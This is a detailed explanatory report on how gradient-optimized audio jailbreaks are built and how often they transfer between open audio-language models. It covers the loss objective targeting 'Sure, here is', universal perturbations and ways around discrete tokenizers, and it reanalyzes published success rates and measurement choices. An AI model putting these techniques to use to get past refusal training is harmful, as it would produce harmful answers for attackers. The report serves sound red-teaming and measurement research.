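# How Often Optimized Audio Jailbreaks Transfer Between Open Audio-Language Models

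## What is an optimized audio jailbreak, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input without first transcribing it to text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is any input that gets past the refusal. To make an optimized audio jailbreak, an attacker starts with an ordinary recording and adjusts it until the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker chooses the adjustments using the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output. The jailbreak transfers if the same sound file also works on a second model that was not used to make it.

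### From sound to answer

The older design for a voice assistant is a cascade, in which a speech recognizer transcribes the words, a text model answers the transcript, and a synthesizer reads the answer aloud. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, call this a strong baseline for many tasks. Its drawbacks are that the transcript loses everything except the words, including the tone that often conveys sarcasm, that the errors of the parts compound, and that the chain is slow. But a cascade also limits attackers in a way that audio-language models don't, because a faint noise that leaves the transcript unchanged leaves the text model's input unchanged too.

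*Voxtral* (2025), the report on a pair of open models from Mistral AI, describes how the models process audio. A thirty-second recording starts as a waveform, a list of 480,000 air-pressure values, 16,000 for each second. The model first turns this list into a mel spectrogram, a grid with 100 columns per second and 128 rows. Each column stands for a moment and each row for a band of frequencies, with narrower bands at low frequencies, roughly as in human hearing. Each cell holds the logarithm of the sound's energy in that band at that moment.

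The 3,000 columns then go into the audio encoder, a neural network that turns sound into vectors. Voxtral's encoder is based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and outputs 50 vectors per second of audio, or 1,500 in all. The adapter, a small set of trained layers, then maps these vectors into the space where the language model keeps its word vectors. In Voxtral it also shortens the sequence by a factor of four, which leaves 375 vectors. Finally, the language backbone, a model first trained on text, takes the 375 vectors together with any written prompt and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

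Other models keep this order but change the numbers. According to *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024), each encoder output in Qwen2-Audio, a frequent subject of jailbreak tests, covers about 40 milliseconds, so the same recording becomes about 750 vectors. The adapter in *SALMONN* (2023) compresses the recording to 88 vectors. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) describes two common kinds of adapter. One is a plain stack of layers that resizes each vector. The other, a Q-Former, uses a fixed set of learned queries to extract information from the encoder's output. Many developers start from an existing encoder, typically Whisper according to *Whisper-AuT* (2026), but the makers of Qwen3-Omni trained their own.

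Developers also often freeze the encoder and the backbone and train mainly the parts between them. SALMONN's developers updated about 0.24% of the parameters. This matters for safety because much of a model's tendency to refuse comes from the backbone's training on text, and that tendency only partly carries over to sound. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, gave twelve models harmful requests without a jailbreak and got harmful answers to 21.5% of the spoken versions, compared with 17.0% of the written ones.

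Everything so far describes continuous models, which pass the encoder's vectors on as they are. Discrete models first convert the sound into tokens from a fixed set. The standard example is *SpeechGPT* (2023). Its encoder computes a vector for each short frame of speech, a clustering step replaces each vector with the number of the nearest cluster, and the model drops immediate repeats. The backbone then receives a string of cluster numbers. Spirit LM and GLM-4-Voice are also discrete. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) count more continuous models than discrete ones.

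### What the attacker computes

Training and attack use the same quantity. During training, developers adjust the model's weights so that the right next token becomes likely, given the audio. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the audio, so that the *wrong* answer becomes likely. In general form:

minimize over δ:  −(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x + δ, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),  with |δₜ| ≤ ε for every t

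Here x is the carrier audio, the recording to which the attacker adds a change δ, which has one number per sample. The target y is an affirmative opening of n tokens, such as "Sure, here is", and P is the probability the model assigns to each token of y in turn. The whole expression is the loss, which is small when the model is likely to begin its answer with y. The bound ε limits how much any single sample can change, so the result still resembles the original recording.

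*SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) adopts an argument from work on text models for targeting the opening of a response rather than a full harmful answer: a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. But optimizing for the opening alone can make the model drift from the request and produce something irrelevant, according to *GRM* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2026). A low loss on the source model therefore does not by itself mean a successful jailbreak on that model, let alone on another.

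Attacks do not always enforce the size limit in the formula. Peri and colleagues included it in their method but ran their attacks without it, because the changes stayed tiny anyway, with roughly a millionth of the energy of the speech. *AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2024) replaces the limit with a minimum stealth score and steers the added noise toward everyday sounds such as car horns or barking dogs. Comparing two attacks therefore requires checking how much each was allowed to change the audio, since "optimized audio" covers anything from a faint hiss to a plainly audible noise.

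Solving this problem requires gradients, because adjusting 480,000 numbers one at a time is impractical. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient, which shows the direction in which a small change to each sample would lower the loss. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. This requires access to the model's weights, and every stage from waveform to answer must respond smoothly to small changes, as the stages of a continuous model do.

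The clustering step of a discrete model keeps the attacker from getting a useful gradient. Suppose a frame of speech lies nearest to cluster 17. A slight change leaves it nearest to that cluster, so the token and the backbone's output stay the same and the gradient is zero. A larger change switches the token abruptly to another number. Neither case shows the attacker which way to adjust the audio. Kang and colleagues call this gradient shattering. They work around it by first searching for a string of audio tokens that would make the model comply, then shaping a waveform that the encoder turns into those tokens. Chen and colleagues instead optimize only on continuous models, where exact gradients exist, and rely on the finished audio transferring to discrete ones.

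### Varieties of optimized change

The simplest attack fits a separate δ to each recording. A universal perturbation is a single δ that the attacker reuses on many recordings, found by minimizing the average loss over a set of them. Chen and colleagues build both kinds. Their universal version also covers an attacker who does not know what the user will say and can only play a sound after the user has finished. The carrier audio in such attacks need not contain a spoken harmful request, and Chen and colleagues also used harmless questions, birdsong and music. *Acoustic Interference* (2026) describes an earlier universal attack, "I am bad" by Gupta and colleagues (2025), which puts the optimized sound before the user's speech rather than after it.

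"Universal" here means across recordings, not across models. Usage varies, and Peri and colleagues, in their closing remarks, use the word for a single perturbation that would jailbreak several systems. In their experiments, they call transfer across recordings *cross-prompt* and transfer across models *cross-model*. A perturbation they fitted to one question did no better than random noise when they applied it to another question on the same model.

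Attacks also differ in which stage of the pipeline they alter. Most alter the waveform, so the result is a sound file that anyone can play to any model. Wang and colleagues instead alter the mel spectrogram, which is computed from the waveform. This is a legitimate way to test a model whose weights one has, but it doesn't produce a sound file. To try the change on another model, a researcher must either insert it at the same point, which works only if both models compute their spectrograms the same way, or reconstruct a waveform and accept some distortion. Wang and colleagues also optimized a separate perturbation on each of the four open models they tested, so their average success rate of 88.46% does not measure transfer.

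Many audio jailbreaks do not optimize the sound. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into four layers: what the speech says, how the voice says it, the signal itself, and the model's internal representations. Optimized waveforms belong to the signal layer, along with cruder edits such as reverberation or a change of speed. Labels in the literature do not always match these layers. Peng and colleagues report a 96.2% success rate for AdvWave, but they ran its black-box version, in which a language model rewrites the wording of the request over many rounds. This version does not use gradients to change the audio, so the figure is not evidence about whether optimized sounds transfer.

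A "text-transferred attack" is a written jailbreak that someone has converted to speech. How well this works seems to depend on the model. Chen and colleagues found that text jailbreaks succeeded 9.1% of the time on average when read aloud to audio-language models, compared with 42.7% for the written originals on text models. Some optimized text contains strings that no synthesizer can pronounce, and other prompts are too long for the encoder. By contrast, *The Alignment Curse* (2026) reports that on newer omni-models, which handle text and audio in one system, spoken text jailbreaks consistently outperformed the audio-only methods in its comparison.

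### Source, target and transfer

Suppose a researcher plays recordings of ten harmful requests to two models, A and B. Before any optimization, A refuses all ten and B refuses nine. The researcher then uses A's gradients to optimize a change to each recording, and A complies with eight of the ten. When the researcher plays the same ten modified files to B without further changes, B complies with two.

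A is the source model, the one whose gradients shaped the audio (papers often call it the surrogate). B is the target model. The white-box success rate, which is the rate on the source itself, is 80%. The transfer rate from A to B is 20%. But B complied with one of the plain recordings anyway, so its no-attack baseline is 10%, and the optimization may account for only one of the two successes. Repeating the exercise with B as the source fills in the rest of the table:

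| | Played to A | Played to B |
|---|---|---|
| No optimized change | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Optimized on A | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Optimized on B | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The lower two rows form a transfer matrix, with source models as rows and target models as columns. The diagonal cells show white-box rates, and the other cells show transfer rates. Transfer rates can differ between the two directions, as they do here. Real studies also differ in what they count as compliance and in which requests they include in the ten.

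*The Alignment Curse* gives the two main reasons researchers fill in such tables. One is scientific. If audio made on A also works on B, the models probably share a weakness, perhaps in the encoder or in how safety training on text extends to sound. If it fails on B, the audio may be exploiting quirks of A's particular weights, in which case researchers would learn little about B by fixing A.

The other reason is that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders query their models but not compute gradients through them, as Peri and colleagues point out. Estimating gradients from queries alone takes many queries, and a provider can cap the number. An attacker can instead optimize on an open model and send the finished sound to the closed one. If that worked reliably, every release of open weights would put other companies' models at risk, but if it rarely works, the risk is mostly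 limited to the released model and, probably, its close relatives. Tests between open models give only indirect evidence about attacks on closed ones, since a commercial system may differ in size, training and filtering, but they let researchers inspect both models.

Peri and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs began this line of work in May 2024. Working mostly with models they had built themselves, they reported average success rates of about 90% for white-box attacks and 10% for transfer. AdvWave followed in December 2024 with its method for discrete models. The universal attacks came in 2025, including one by Chen and colleagues, who optimized on eight continuous models and included two open discrete models among their transfer targets. In the newest test, *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (October 2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues passed optimized changes unaltered between Qwen2-Audio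 and another open model, LLaMA-Omni, and found no transfer in either direction.

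## What does a transfer rate count?

In the example with models A and B, each model answered each file once, all ten requests counted, and it was obvious which answers complied. In a real experiment, researchers have to decide each of these points, and their decisions can change the reported rate severalfold. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken the problem to a drug trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Both figures may be accurate, but they measure different things, so adding patients wouldn't make them comparable.

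### One try or ten

Many models pick their words partly at random, so the same file can meet a refusal on one try and get a harmful answer on the next. For this reason Chen, Song and colleagues, the team behind AUDIOJAILBREAK, play every file to the target ten times and report two attack success rates. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if file i succeeds on try j and 0 if it fails, and let N be the number of files. Then:

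ASR₁ = (1/10N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

ASR₂ = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

ASR₁ is the share of all tries that succeed. ASR₂ is the share of files that succeed at least once in ten tries, since the maximum is 1 if any try works.

Suppose ten files get ten tries each. Four files succeed once each, two succeed three times each, and the other four never succeed. ASR₁ is 10%, because ten of the 100 tries succeeded. ASR₂ is 60%, because six of the ten files succeeded at least once. If a single file had produced all ten successes, both rates would be 10%. With ten tries per file, ASR₂ can be anywhere from ASR₁ to ten times ASR₁, up to a maximum of 100%. One pair of models in AUDIOJAILBREAK has rates close to the example's, with an ASR₁ of 10.0% and an ASR₂ of 66.7%. For some other targets the two rates are always equal, as they would be if the model gave the same answer every time.

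Both measures are legitimate. ASR₁ estimates the chance that one playback works, while ASR₂ applies to an attacker who can replay the file and notice when it succeeds. But ASR₂ magnifies small chances. If a model complies with a request on 2% of tries, independently each time, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. At 5% per try, it is 40%.

Measured success can also depend on the decoding method. Under greedy decoding, a model always outputs its most probable next token, so its answer is repeatable. Under sampling, it picks each token at random, weighted by probability. Chen, Kim and colleagues tested both in their October 2026 audit of AdvWave-P, a version of AdvWave that adds a small change to the whole waveform. On Qwen2-Audio, the source model, the attack succeeded on 76.7% of 520 requests with greedy decoding. In three runs with sampling, the rate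 ranged from 56% to 75%. That is a wider spread than chance should produce with that many requests, and the researchers could not explain it.

For text models, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average one-try rate hardly changed as they raised the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is), except at the highest values. But the chance of success spread out much more from prompt to prompt. Two experiments could therefore have the same ASR₁ but different ASR₂.

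A related choice affects the white-box rate, which readers naturally compare with a transfer rate. Peri and colleagues stopped optimizing a recording as soon as the source model gave an answer that counted as a jailbreak, so the attack had up to 100 steps in which to succeed on that model. A finished file played to another model doesn't get those repeated chances. In the audit, for two of the perturbation sizes tested, success on 50 requests was 84% and 76% during optimization, but only 32% and 40% when the researchers reloaded the files and ran the same model afresh. Some of the gap between a white-box rate and a transfer rate may therefore not come from changing models.

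### Which requests go into the denominator

Suppose a researcher optimizes recordings of 100 harmful requests and 50 of them succeed on the source model. The target complies with 20 of the plain recordings and refuses 80. Played the optimized files, the target complies with 26. Eighteen of these are requests it answered anyway (the added noise spoiled the other two), and eight are new. Suppose also that all eight new successes worked on the source, and that ten of the 20 easy requests did as well, nine of which still work on the target. The same 100 answers then give four different transfer rates:

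| Requests the researcher counts | Successes | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26 of 100 | 26% |
| Only those the target refused without an attack | 8 of 80 | 10% |
| Only those that succeeded on the source | 17 of 50 | 34% |
| Only those that meet both conditions | 8 of 40 | 20% |

Wang and colleagues, who built the spectrogram attack GRM, count all requests. The audit does too, and also reports the no-attack baseline. Peri and colleagues and the AUDIOJAILBREAK team exclude requests that the target model answers without an attack. *The Alignment Curse*, which studies text jailbreaks converted to speech rather than optimized audio, tests transfer only for prompts that succeeded on the source model.

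Counting only files that work on their source model makes sense for studying shared weaknesses, because a file that fails there provides little evidence about what the two models have in common. But the resulting rate leaves out how many files the attacker had to throw away. The restriction changes the rate little if nearly every file works on the source, but can double it if only half do.

Leaving out the requests that the target answers anyway comes closest to isolating the effect of the optimization. One drawback is that each target ends up with its own set of requests. Peri and colleagues began with 360 recordings and kept 302 for one of their own models but only 158 for SpeechGPT. The recordings kept for a weakly trained model are probably the ones it refuses most firmly, so the tests for two targets in the same matrix may differ in difficulty.

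The other problem arises when the plain recording gets fewer tries than the optimized one. If the target answers a request 5% of the time, it will usually refuse a single try with the plain recording, so the request stays in the test. Ten tries with the optimized file then have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, even if the optimization did nothing.

### Plain speech and random noise

A model may comply with a request in modified audio because it would have complied anyway, because any disturbance to the audio makes it more likely to comply, or because of the specific change found by gradient optimization. Only the third is evidence that the attack works. A baseline with no attack measures the first, and adding unoptimized noise of similar size to the requests measures the second.

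GRM has both controls on Qwen2-Audio. Wang and colleagues tested 104 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of 520 harmful requests that the audit also uses:

| Audio played to Qwen2-Audio | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | 20 of 104 | 19.23% |
| Speech with random noise | 22 of 104 | 21.15% |
| Speech with the optimized change | 96 of 104 | 92.31% |

Two more requests succeeded with noise under the same size limit as the optimized change, and the optimized change added another 74. The controls barely affect the conclusion at rates this high, but transfer rates are usually much lower. Among the four models in GRM, the no-attack baseline ranges from 6.73% for MERaLiON to 25.96% for LLaMA-Omni2. A 25% transfer rate would therefore be a large increase for MERaLiON but no increase for LLaMA-Omni2.

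Peri and colleagues optimized audio on two of their own models and tested it on SpeechGPT. It succeeded on 6.3% and 10.4% of the recordings that SpeechGPT had originally handled safely, while random noise succeeded on 20.3% and 22.2%, depending on its loudness. But they tried the noise three times per recording and counted a success if any of the three worked. If the tries were independent, a single try would succeed about 7% or 8% of the time, roughly the same as the transferred audio. With or without that adjustment, using the source models' gradients gave no visible advantage over noise on SpeechGPT. Without the noise control, the 10.4% would have looked like modest transfer.

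Baselines also differ between papers, even for the same model. When plain AdvBench requests were played to Qwen2-Audio, the audit reported a success rate of 0.8%, while GRM reported 19.23%. The two teams used different synthetic voices and different methods of labeling the answers, and neither paper separates the effects of these choices. LLaMA-Omni, the other model in the audit, complied with 41% of plain requests. Optimizing the audio directly on that model raised the rate only to 61%, which leaves little room to detect a weaker, transferred effect.

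### Who decides that an answer is harmful?

The simplest automatic test checks whether the answer begins with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". This is a poor test for optimized attacks because the attacker optimized the audio to produce that phrase.

Wang and colleagues show how an answer can drift after such an opening. They asked Qwen2-Audio to write a script that harvests and sells user data. The model refused the plain recording. With the optimized change, it answered "Sure! Here is a step-by-step guide" and then explained how to write a short-film script by developing a concept, drafting an outline and revising. The opening matched the target almost perfectly, but the advice was harmless. A model can also neither refuse nor comply because it misunderstands the question. In tests by Peri and colleagues, a model asked about laundering money talked about lending money, apparently because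 it had misheard. Peri and colleagues therefore count an answer as a jailbreak only if it is both unsafe and relevant to the question.

Matching the opening is the right test in one case, AUDIOJAILBREAK's second scenario, where the attacker plays a sound after a user's harmless question to make the model begin with a fixed rude phrase. Getting that phrase is much easier than getting a detailed answer to a harmful request, so success rates in the two scenarios should be kept separate.

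For harmful requests, most researchers now use an automated judge, a classifier or language model that labels each answer. Judges disagree, sometimes by a lot. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) used two judges to score attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B at three limits on the size of the change to the audio. The success rate ranged from 65.2% to 87.0% under StrongREJECT but never fell below 82.6% under LlamaGuard.

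When Chen, Song and colleagues tried Llama Guard 3 as a defense against their basic attack, it flagged 75.6% of the cases it should have passed as safe. Some of these were replies that only said "Sure, here is", repeated the request, and stopped. Wang and colleagues used the same classifier as the judge for GRM. The 75.6% figure may not apply directly to that use, since a defensive filter can react to the request as well as the answer, and the judge did correctly pass the film-script reply. But if such errors remain, they will inflate the rate for optimized audio more than the rates for the baselines, because optimization makes empty affirmative replies more common.

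### Correcting for the judge's errors

Chen, Kim and colleagues measured the error rates of their judge, GPT-4o-mini with a grading prompt taken from AdvWave. One author labeled 220 answers, 120 of them to optimized audio, without knowing which condition each came from. The author counted 99 of those 120 as jailbreaks, and the judge missed 13 of the 99, a false-negative rate (FNR) of 0.131. The author counted the other 21 as harmless, and the judge flagged two of them, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.095.

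These two rates allow a correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimate. If t is the true success rate, the judge's rate q consists of the real jailbreaks it catches plus the harmless answers it wrongly flags:

q = t · (1 − FNR) + (1 − t) · FPR

Solving for t and putting in the audit's numbers gives:

t = (q − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR) = (0.767 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095 − 0.131) = 0.672 / 0.774 ≈ 0.87

So a judged rate of 76.7% becomes about 87%. Allowing for the small number of labeled answers, the range is roughly 83% to 95%.

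The correction raises the rate here because most attacks succeeded, so there were many jailbreaks to miss and few harmless answers to flag wrongly. When rates are low, the correction lowers them. With the same error rates, a judged transfer rate of 12% would fall to about 3%, and a judged 5% would become an impossible −6%. This problem arose in the audit when removing one band of frequencies from the optimized change cut the judged rate to 5%. The audit leaves all such rates uncorrected.

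The negative number suggests that the error rates depend on the kind of answer. On plain recordings the judge flagged only 0.8% of all answers, so its false-positive rate there must be far below 9.5%. An answer that begins by agreeing and then drifts off is harder to label than a flat refusal. Since transferred audio could produce either, correcting a transfer rate would require new human labels for the target's answers to that audio.

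The audit also checked GPT-4o-mini against a stricter model, GPT-5.6-sol, on a subset of 50 requests. The success rate was 64% under the stricter model, compared with 76% under GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini overcounts jailbreaks, whereas the human labels suggest that it undercounts them. With only one human annotator, it's hard to say whether the labels or the stricter model is more accurate.

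### Which comparisons survive

The four main studies differ on nearly every choice described so far:

| Study | Requests counted | Answers per file | Judge | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peri and colleagues (2024) | Those the target handled safely without an attack | On the source, optimization stops at the first success; noise gets three tries | Claude 2.1; the answer must be unsafe and relevant | None enforced; speech has about a million times the energy of the change |
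| Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) | Those that fail without an attack | Ten, with each model's own randomness | A HarmBench classifier based on Llama 2 | 1 per waveform sample for changes fitted to one recording; 0.02 for universal ones |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | All | One | Llama Guard 3 | 0.5 per spectrogram cell, usually in selected frequency bands |
| Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) | All, with the baseline alongside | One, greedy; sampling as a check | GPT-4o-mini, checked against one human | 0.01 per waveform sample |

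Comparing an ASR₂ figure from AUDIOJAILBREAK with a rate from GRM or the audit would be the clearest mistake, because those two use one answer per file. ASR₁ is closer to their rates, but it still excludes requests that succeed without an attack.

The choice of denominator matters less when the rate is close to 100%. GRM succeeded on 96 of 104 requests on Qwen2-Audio, and 20 of the 104 also worked as plain speech. Even if all 20 are among the successes, the other 76 came from the 84 requests that the model refused as plain speech, so the rate on refused requests is between 90% and 100%. If a transferred attack instead succeeded on 26 of the 104 requests, or 25%, its rate on refused requests could be anywhere from 7% to 31%. Without results for each request, a low rate in GRM's format therefore can't be converted into AUDIOJAILBREAK's.

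Transfer rates also can't be compared between papers that set different limits on how much an attack can change the audio. Waveform samples run from −1 to 1, so AUDIOJAILBREAK's limit of 1 barely constrains the attacker, while the audit's limit is a hundred times smaller. GRM's limit of 0.5 applies to cells of a spectrogram, so it isn't in the same units as the other two. If audio transfers in AUDIOJAILBREAK but not in the audit, the reason may be the models, the method or the amount of noise. A reader can't adjust for this by assuming that larger changes always work better, because in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* success did not rise steadily with the limit.

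The most reliable comparisons are between source models tested on the same target in one study, with the same requests, judge and decoding. Comparing targets within a study is less reliable, because baselines differ and some studies drop different requests for each target. Across papers, a very large difference may still reflect a real difference in transfer, but a ten-point difference between low transfer rates could come entirely from how the researchers counted.

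## How often did attacks transfer in the largest test, across ten open models?

Chen, Song and colleagues ran the largest transfer test for their paper AUDIOJAILBREAK, posted in May 2025 and later revised. They optimized audio on eight continuous models, then played it to those eight and two discrete models. Audio optimized on one model succeeded on a different model in about 14% of tries, compared with about 70% on the source model. Success on other models depended more on the target than on the source. Average rates by target ranged from about 0.5% on Qwen2-Audio to 37% on BLSP, but the BLSP figure comes from only about 13 requests.

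### What the researchers played to the models

The eight source models were Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio, Mini-Omni, Mini-Omni2, SALMONN, LLaMA-Omni, BLSP and LLaSM. The two discrete models, SpeechGPT and ICHIGO, served only as targets.

The test used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, picked to avoid near-duplicates. A speech synthesizer read them aloud, and the recordings served as the carrier audio, so every file in the test contained its harmful request as speech. Each file was tried ten times on each target, excluding requests that the target answered without an attack.

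The attack did not drown out the speech, although the size limit on the change was loose enough to allow it. Whisper transcribed the optimized files with almost no word errors. In a listening test with 30 people, 83% of the responses to these files reported a harmful instruction, about the same as the 77% for unmodified recordings. A target model that refused a transferred file had therefore probably understood the request well enough to refuse it.

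The researchers judged the answers with a classifier instructed not to count vague or very short replies. This should exclude many of the empty "Sure, here is" answers.

### Average rates

Eight source models and ten target models make 80 pairs. Eight of these pair a model with itself, and the paper gives no result for audio made on BLSP and played to SALMONN, which leaves 71 transfer rates. The averages below are not in the paper. They are calculated from its published rates, with every pair weighted equally.

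| Audio played to | Share of tries that succeeded (ASR₁) | Share of files that succeeded at least once in ten tries (ASR₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own source model | 70% | 81% |
| A different model | 14% | 27% |

Switching to a different model reduced the attack's success rate by about four fifths with one try and by about two thirds with up to ten. The white-box rates used for the first row are the same in the original paper and the revision.

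Transfer rates varied more by target model than by source model. Averages of the 71 rates ranged from about 7% to 17% when grouped by source, and from about 0.5% to 37% when grouped by target.

The source averages aren't perfectly comparable because each leaves out a different target. BLSP's average omits BLSP itself, the easiest target, and has no result for SALMONN. Qwen2-Audio's average omits Qwen2-Audio, the hardest target. At these rates, omitting one very hard target raises an average by a point or two, much less than the spread between targets.

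### One source, nine targets

Transfer from LLaSM, one of the better sources, depended heavily on the target and the measure. Each pair of rates in this table lists ASR₁ first and ASR₂ second. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| Target | Optimized on the target itself | Optimized on LLaSM | Files from LLaSM that worked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 69.2% / 69.2% | 30.8% / 30.8% | 4 of 13 |
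| LLaMA-Omni | 53.6% / 53.6% | 28.6% / 28.6% | 8 of 28 |
| ICHIGO | – | 22.2% / 22.2% | 6 of 27 |
| SALMONN | 100% / 100% | 20.0% / 66.7% | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen-Audio | 82.5% / 87.5% | 17.5% / 37.5% | 3 of 8 |
| Mini-Omni | 40.3% / 70.0% | 15.8% / 47.5% | 19 of 40 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 48.7% / 78.3% | 3.9% / 21.7% | 10 of 46, or 5 of 23 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83.6% / 90.0% | 1.8% / 4.0% | 2 of 50 |
| SpeechGPT | – | 1.4% / 9.1% | 4 of 44, or 2 of 22 |

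BLSP, LLaMA-Omni and ICHIGO are the top three targets by ASR₁ and the only three with identical rates in both measures. They apparently give the same answer every time, so a file that works on one of them works in all ten tries. On the other six models, a file may work only once or twice. By ASR₂, SALMONN comes first, followed by Mini-Omni and Qwen-Audio, and BLSP drops to fourth. BLSP's position as the easiest target by ASR₁ is therefore partly a result of how it generates text. Qwen2-Audio and SpeechGPT rank lowest by both measures.

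How often direct attacks work on a model poorly predicts how often attacks transferred from another model will. Attacks optimized and tested on Qwen2-Audio worked in 83.6% of tries, about twice the rate for attacks optimized and tested on Mini-Omni. But audio optimized on LLaSM worked almost nine times as often on Mini-Omni as on Qwen2-Audio.

The two discrete models differ widely. Audio optimized on LLaSM succeeded on ICHIGO in 22.2% of tries and on SpeechGPT in 1.4%. With BLSP as the source, the rates were 18.5% and 2.7%. Converting sound to tokens therefore doesn't always block transferred audio, even though the attacker made it without a gradient from the tokenizing step. With only two discrete models in the test, it's hard to say which is typical.

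Transfer may also depend on direction. Audio optimized on LLaSM succeeded on BLSP in 30.8% of tries, while audio optimized on BLSP succeeded on LLaSM in only 1.5%. Most of this twentyfold gap arises because BLSP gives the same answer to a given file on every try. Counting files that worked at least once, the rates are 30.8% (four of 13) and 10.3% (four of 39). A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

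### How many requests are behind each rate?

The numbers of requests in the table are inferred from the success rates. If all 50 requests had counted, every ASR₂ would be a multiple of 2%, but Qwen-Audio's is 37.5%, or three eighths. Its white-box rate is 87.5%, or seven eighths, so the test on Qwen-Audio probably used eight requests. BLSP's rates are all thirteenths and SALMONN's are thirds, which suggests 13 and three requests. Multiples of these numbers would also fit (six requests for SALMONN, for example), so these are the smallest samples that match, and the true counts could be larger. For Mini-Omni2 and SpeechGPT, two sample sizes fit about equally well.

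For SpeechGPT, the larger size of 44 requests is more likely. In a separate check, Chen, Song and colleagues played it plain recordings of 50 AdvBench requests, and 16% succeeded at least once in ten tries. Excluding those requests would leave 42, much closer to 44 than to 22. The same check on Mini-Omni would leave 41, compared with the 40 that its transfer rates imply.

The samples are small because the test drops any request the target model answers without an attack. If only three of 50 requests remained for SALMONN, it had already given harmful answers to the other 47. By the same reasoning, Qwen-Audio had answered 42 and BLSP 37. Since these models answered most of the requests without a jailbreak, their transfer rates describe only the few that remained, which may be unusual.

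SALMONN's white-box rate of 100% therefore probably means three successes out of three. A Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the true rates that fit a small sample, runs from 44% to 100% for that result. The transfer rates are no more precise:

| Audio from LLaSM played to | Files that worked at least once | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 2 of 3 | 21% to 94% |
| Qwen-Audio | 3 of 8 | 14% to 69% |
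| BLSP | 4 of 13 | 13% to 58% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 8 of 28 | 15% to 47% |
| Mini-Omni | 19 of 40 | 33% to 63% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2 of 50 | 1% to 13% |

The intervals for the first five targets overlap, so the order among them could easily change with a new set of requests. Qwen2-Audio's interval lies entirely below Mini-Omni's and LLaMA-Omni's. Repeating each file ten times doesn't narrow these intervals much, because all ten tries test the same request.

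In the revised paper, Chen, Song and colleagues repeated the white-box attacks, but not the transfer test, on all 520 AdvBench requests, which provides a direct check on how far small samples can mislead. The table lists the models by the number of requests that counted in the original run.

| Model | Requests counted, of 50 | ASR₁, 50-request set | ASR₁, full set | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
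| SALMONN | 3 | 100% | 88.5% | −11.5 |
| Qwen-Audio | 8 | 82.5% | 72.7% | −9.8 |
| BLSP | 13 | 69.2% | 85.6% | +16.4 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 28 | 53.6% | 62.5% | +8.9 |
| Mini-Omni | 40 | 40.3% | 42.1% | +1.8 |
| LLaSM | 43 | 85.8% | 87.4% | +1.6 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 23 or 46 | 48.7% | 42.3% | −6.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 50 | 83.6% | 86.7% | +3.1 |

The researchers conclude that the two sets give similar results and that the 50 requests are representative. This holds for the average, which changed by less than a point, but the three models with the smallest samples had the three largest changes, between 10 and 16 points. The transfer rates for these three models, which include BLSP, the easiest target, probably have errors at least that large.

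LLaSM's sample also seems to have changed between experiments. Its white-box rates are consistent with a sample of 43 requests, but the 10.3% rate for audio from BLSP is consistent with 39. LLaSM's answers vary from try to try, so a second run without an attack might well have excluded a few more requests. A change in the set-up could also explain the difference.

Small samples also distort the overall average, because a pair with three requests counts as much as a pair with 50. For LLaSM's nine targets, weighting each pair equally gives an average of 15.8% for ASR₁ and 29.8% for ASR₂. Pooling all the requests gives 11% to 13% for ASR₁ and 22% to 24% for ASR₂, depending on which sample sizes are correct for Mini-Omni2 and SpeechGPT. If the same is true of the other sources, the 14% average somewhat overstates the transfer rate for a typical refused request.

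An attacker might care more about how many new harmful answers a transferred file produces. Audio from LLaSM produced 19 from Mini-Omni but four from BLSP, three from Qwen-Audio and two from SALMONN. The last three models look vulnerable in the transfer test mainly because few requests remained, so a few new successes were enough to give a high rate.

### Would random noise have done as well?

The transfer test has no noise control, so a success doesn't prove that the source model's gradients contributed anything.

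BLSP, LLaMA-Omni and ICHIGO always give the same answer to the same file, so having ten tries can't by itself explain the successful attacks on them. The change to the audio must have altered their answers. But any disturbance to the audio might have done that, especially on BLSP, which had already answered about three quarters of the plain requests and may have been close to answering others.

In tests by Peri and colleagues, noise succeeded against SpeechGPT at a rate equivalent to roughly 7% or 8% per try, compared with the 1.4% and 2.7% that Chen, Song and colleagues found with audio transferred from LLaSM and BLSP. The requests and judges differed, so this doesn't show that noise works better than transferred audio. But it does make it hard to credit the optimization with the transferred audio's few successes.

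The narrow range between sources, which averaged 7% to 17%, also suggests that the targets were reacting mostly to disturbance. If the success of transferred audio depended mainly on what its source model had in common with the target, some sources should do much better than others on a given target. Averaging over nine targets could hide a few such strong pairings, however. LLaMA-Omni complied with eight of 28 files from LLaSM and three of 28 from BLSP, but these counts are too small to decide between the two explanations.

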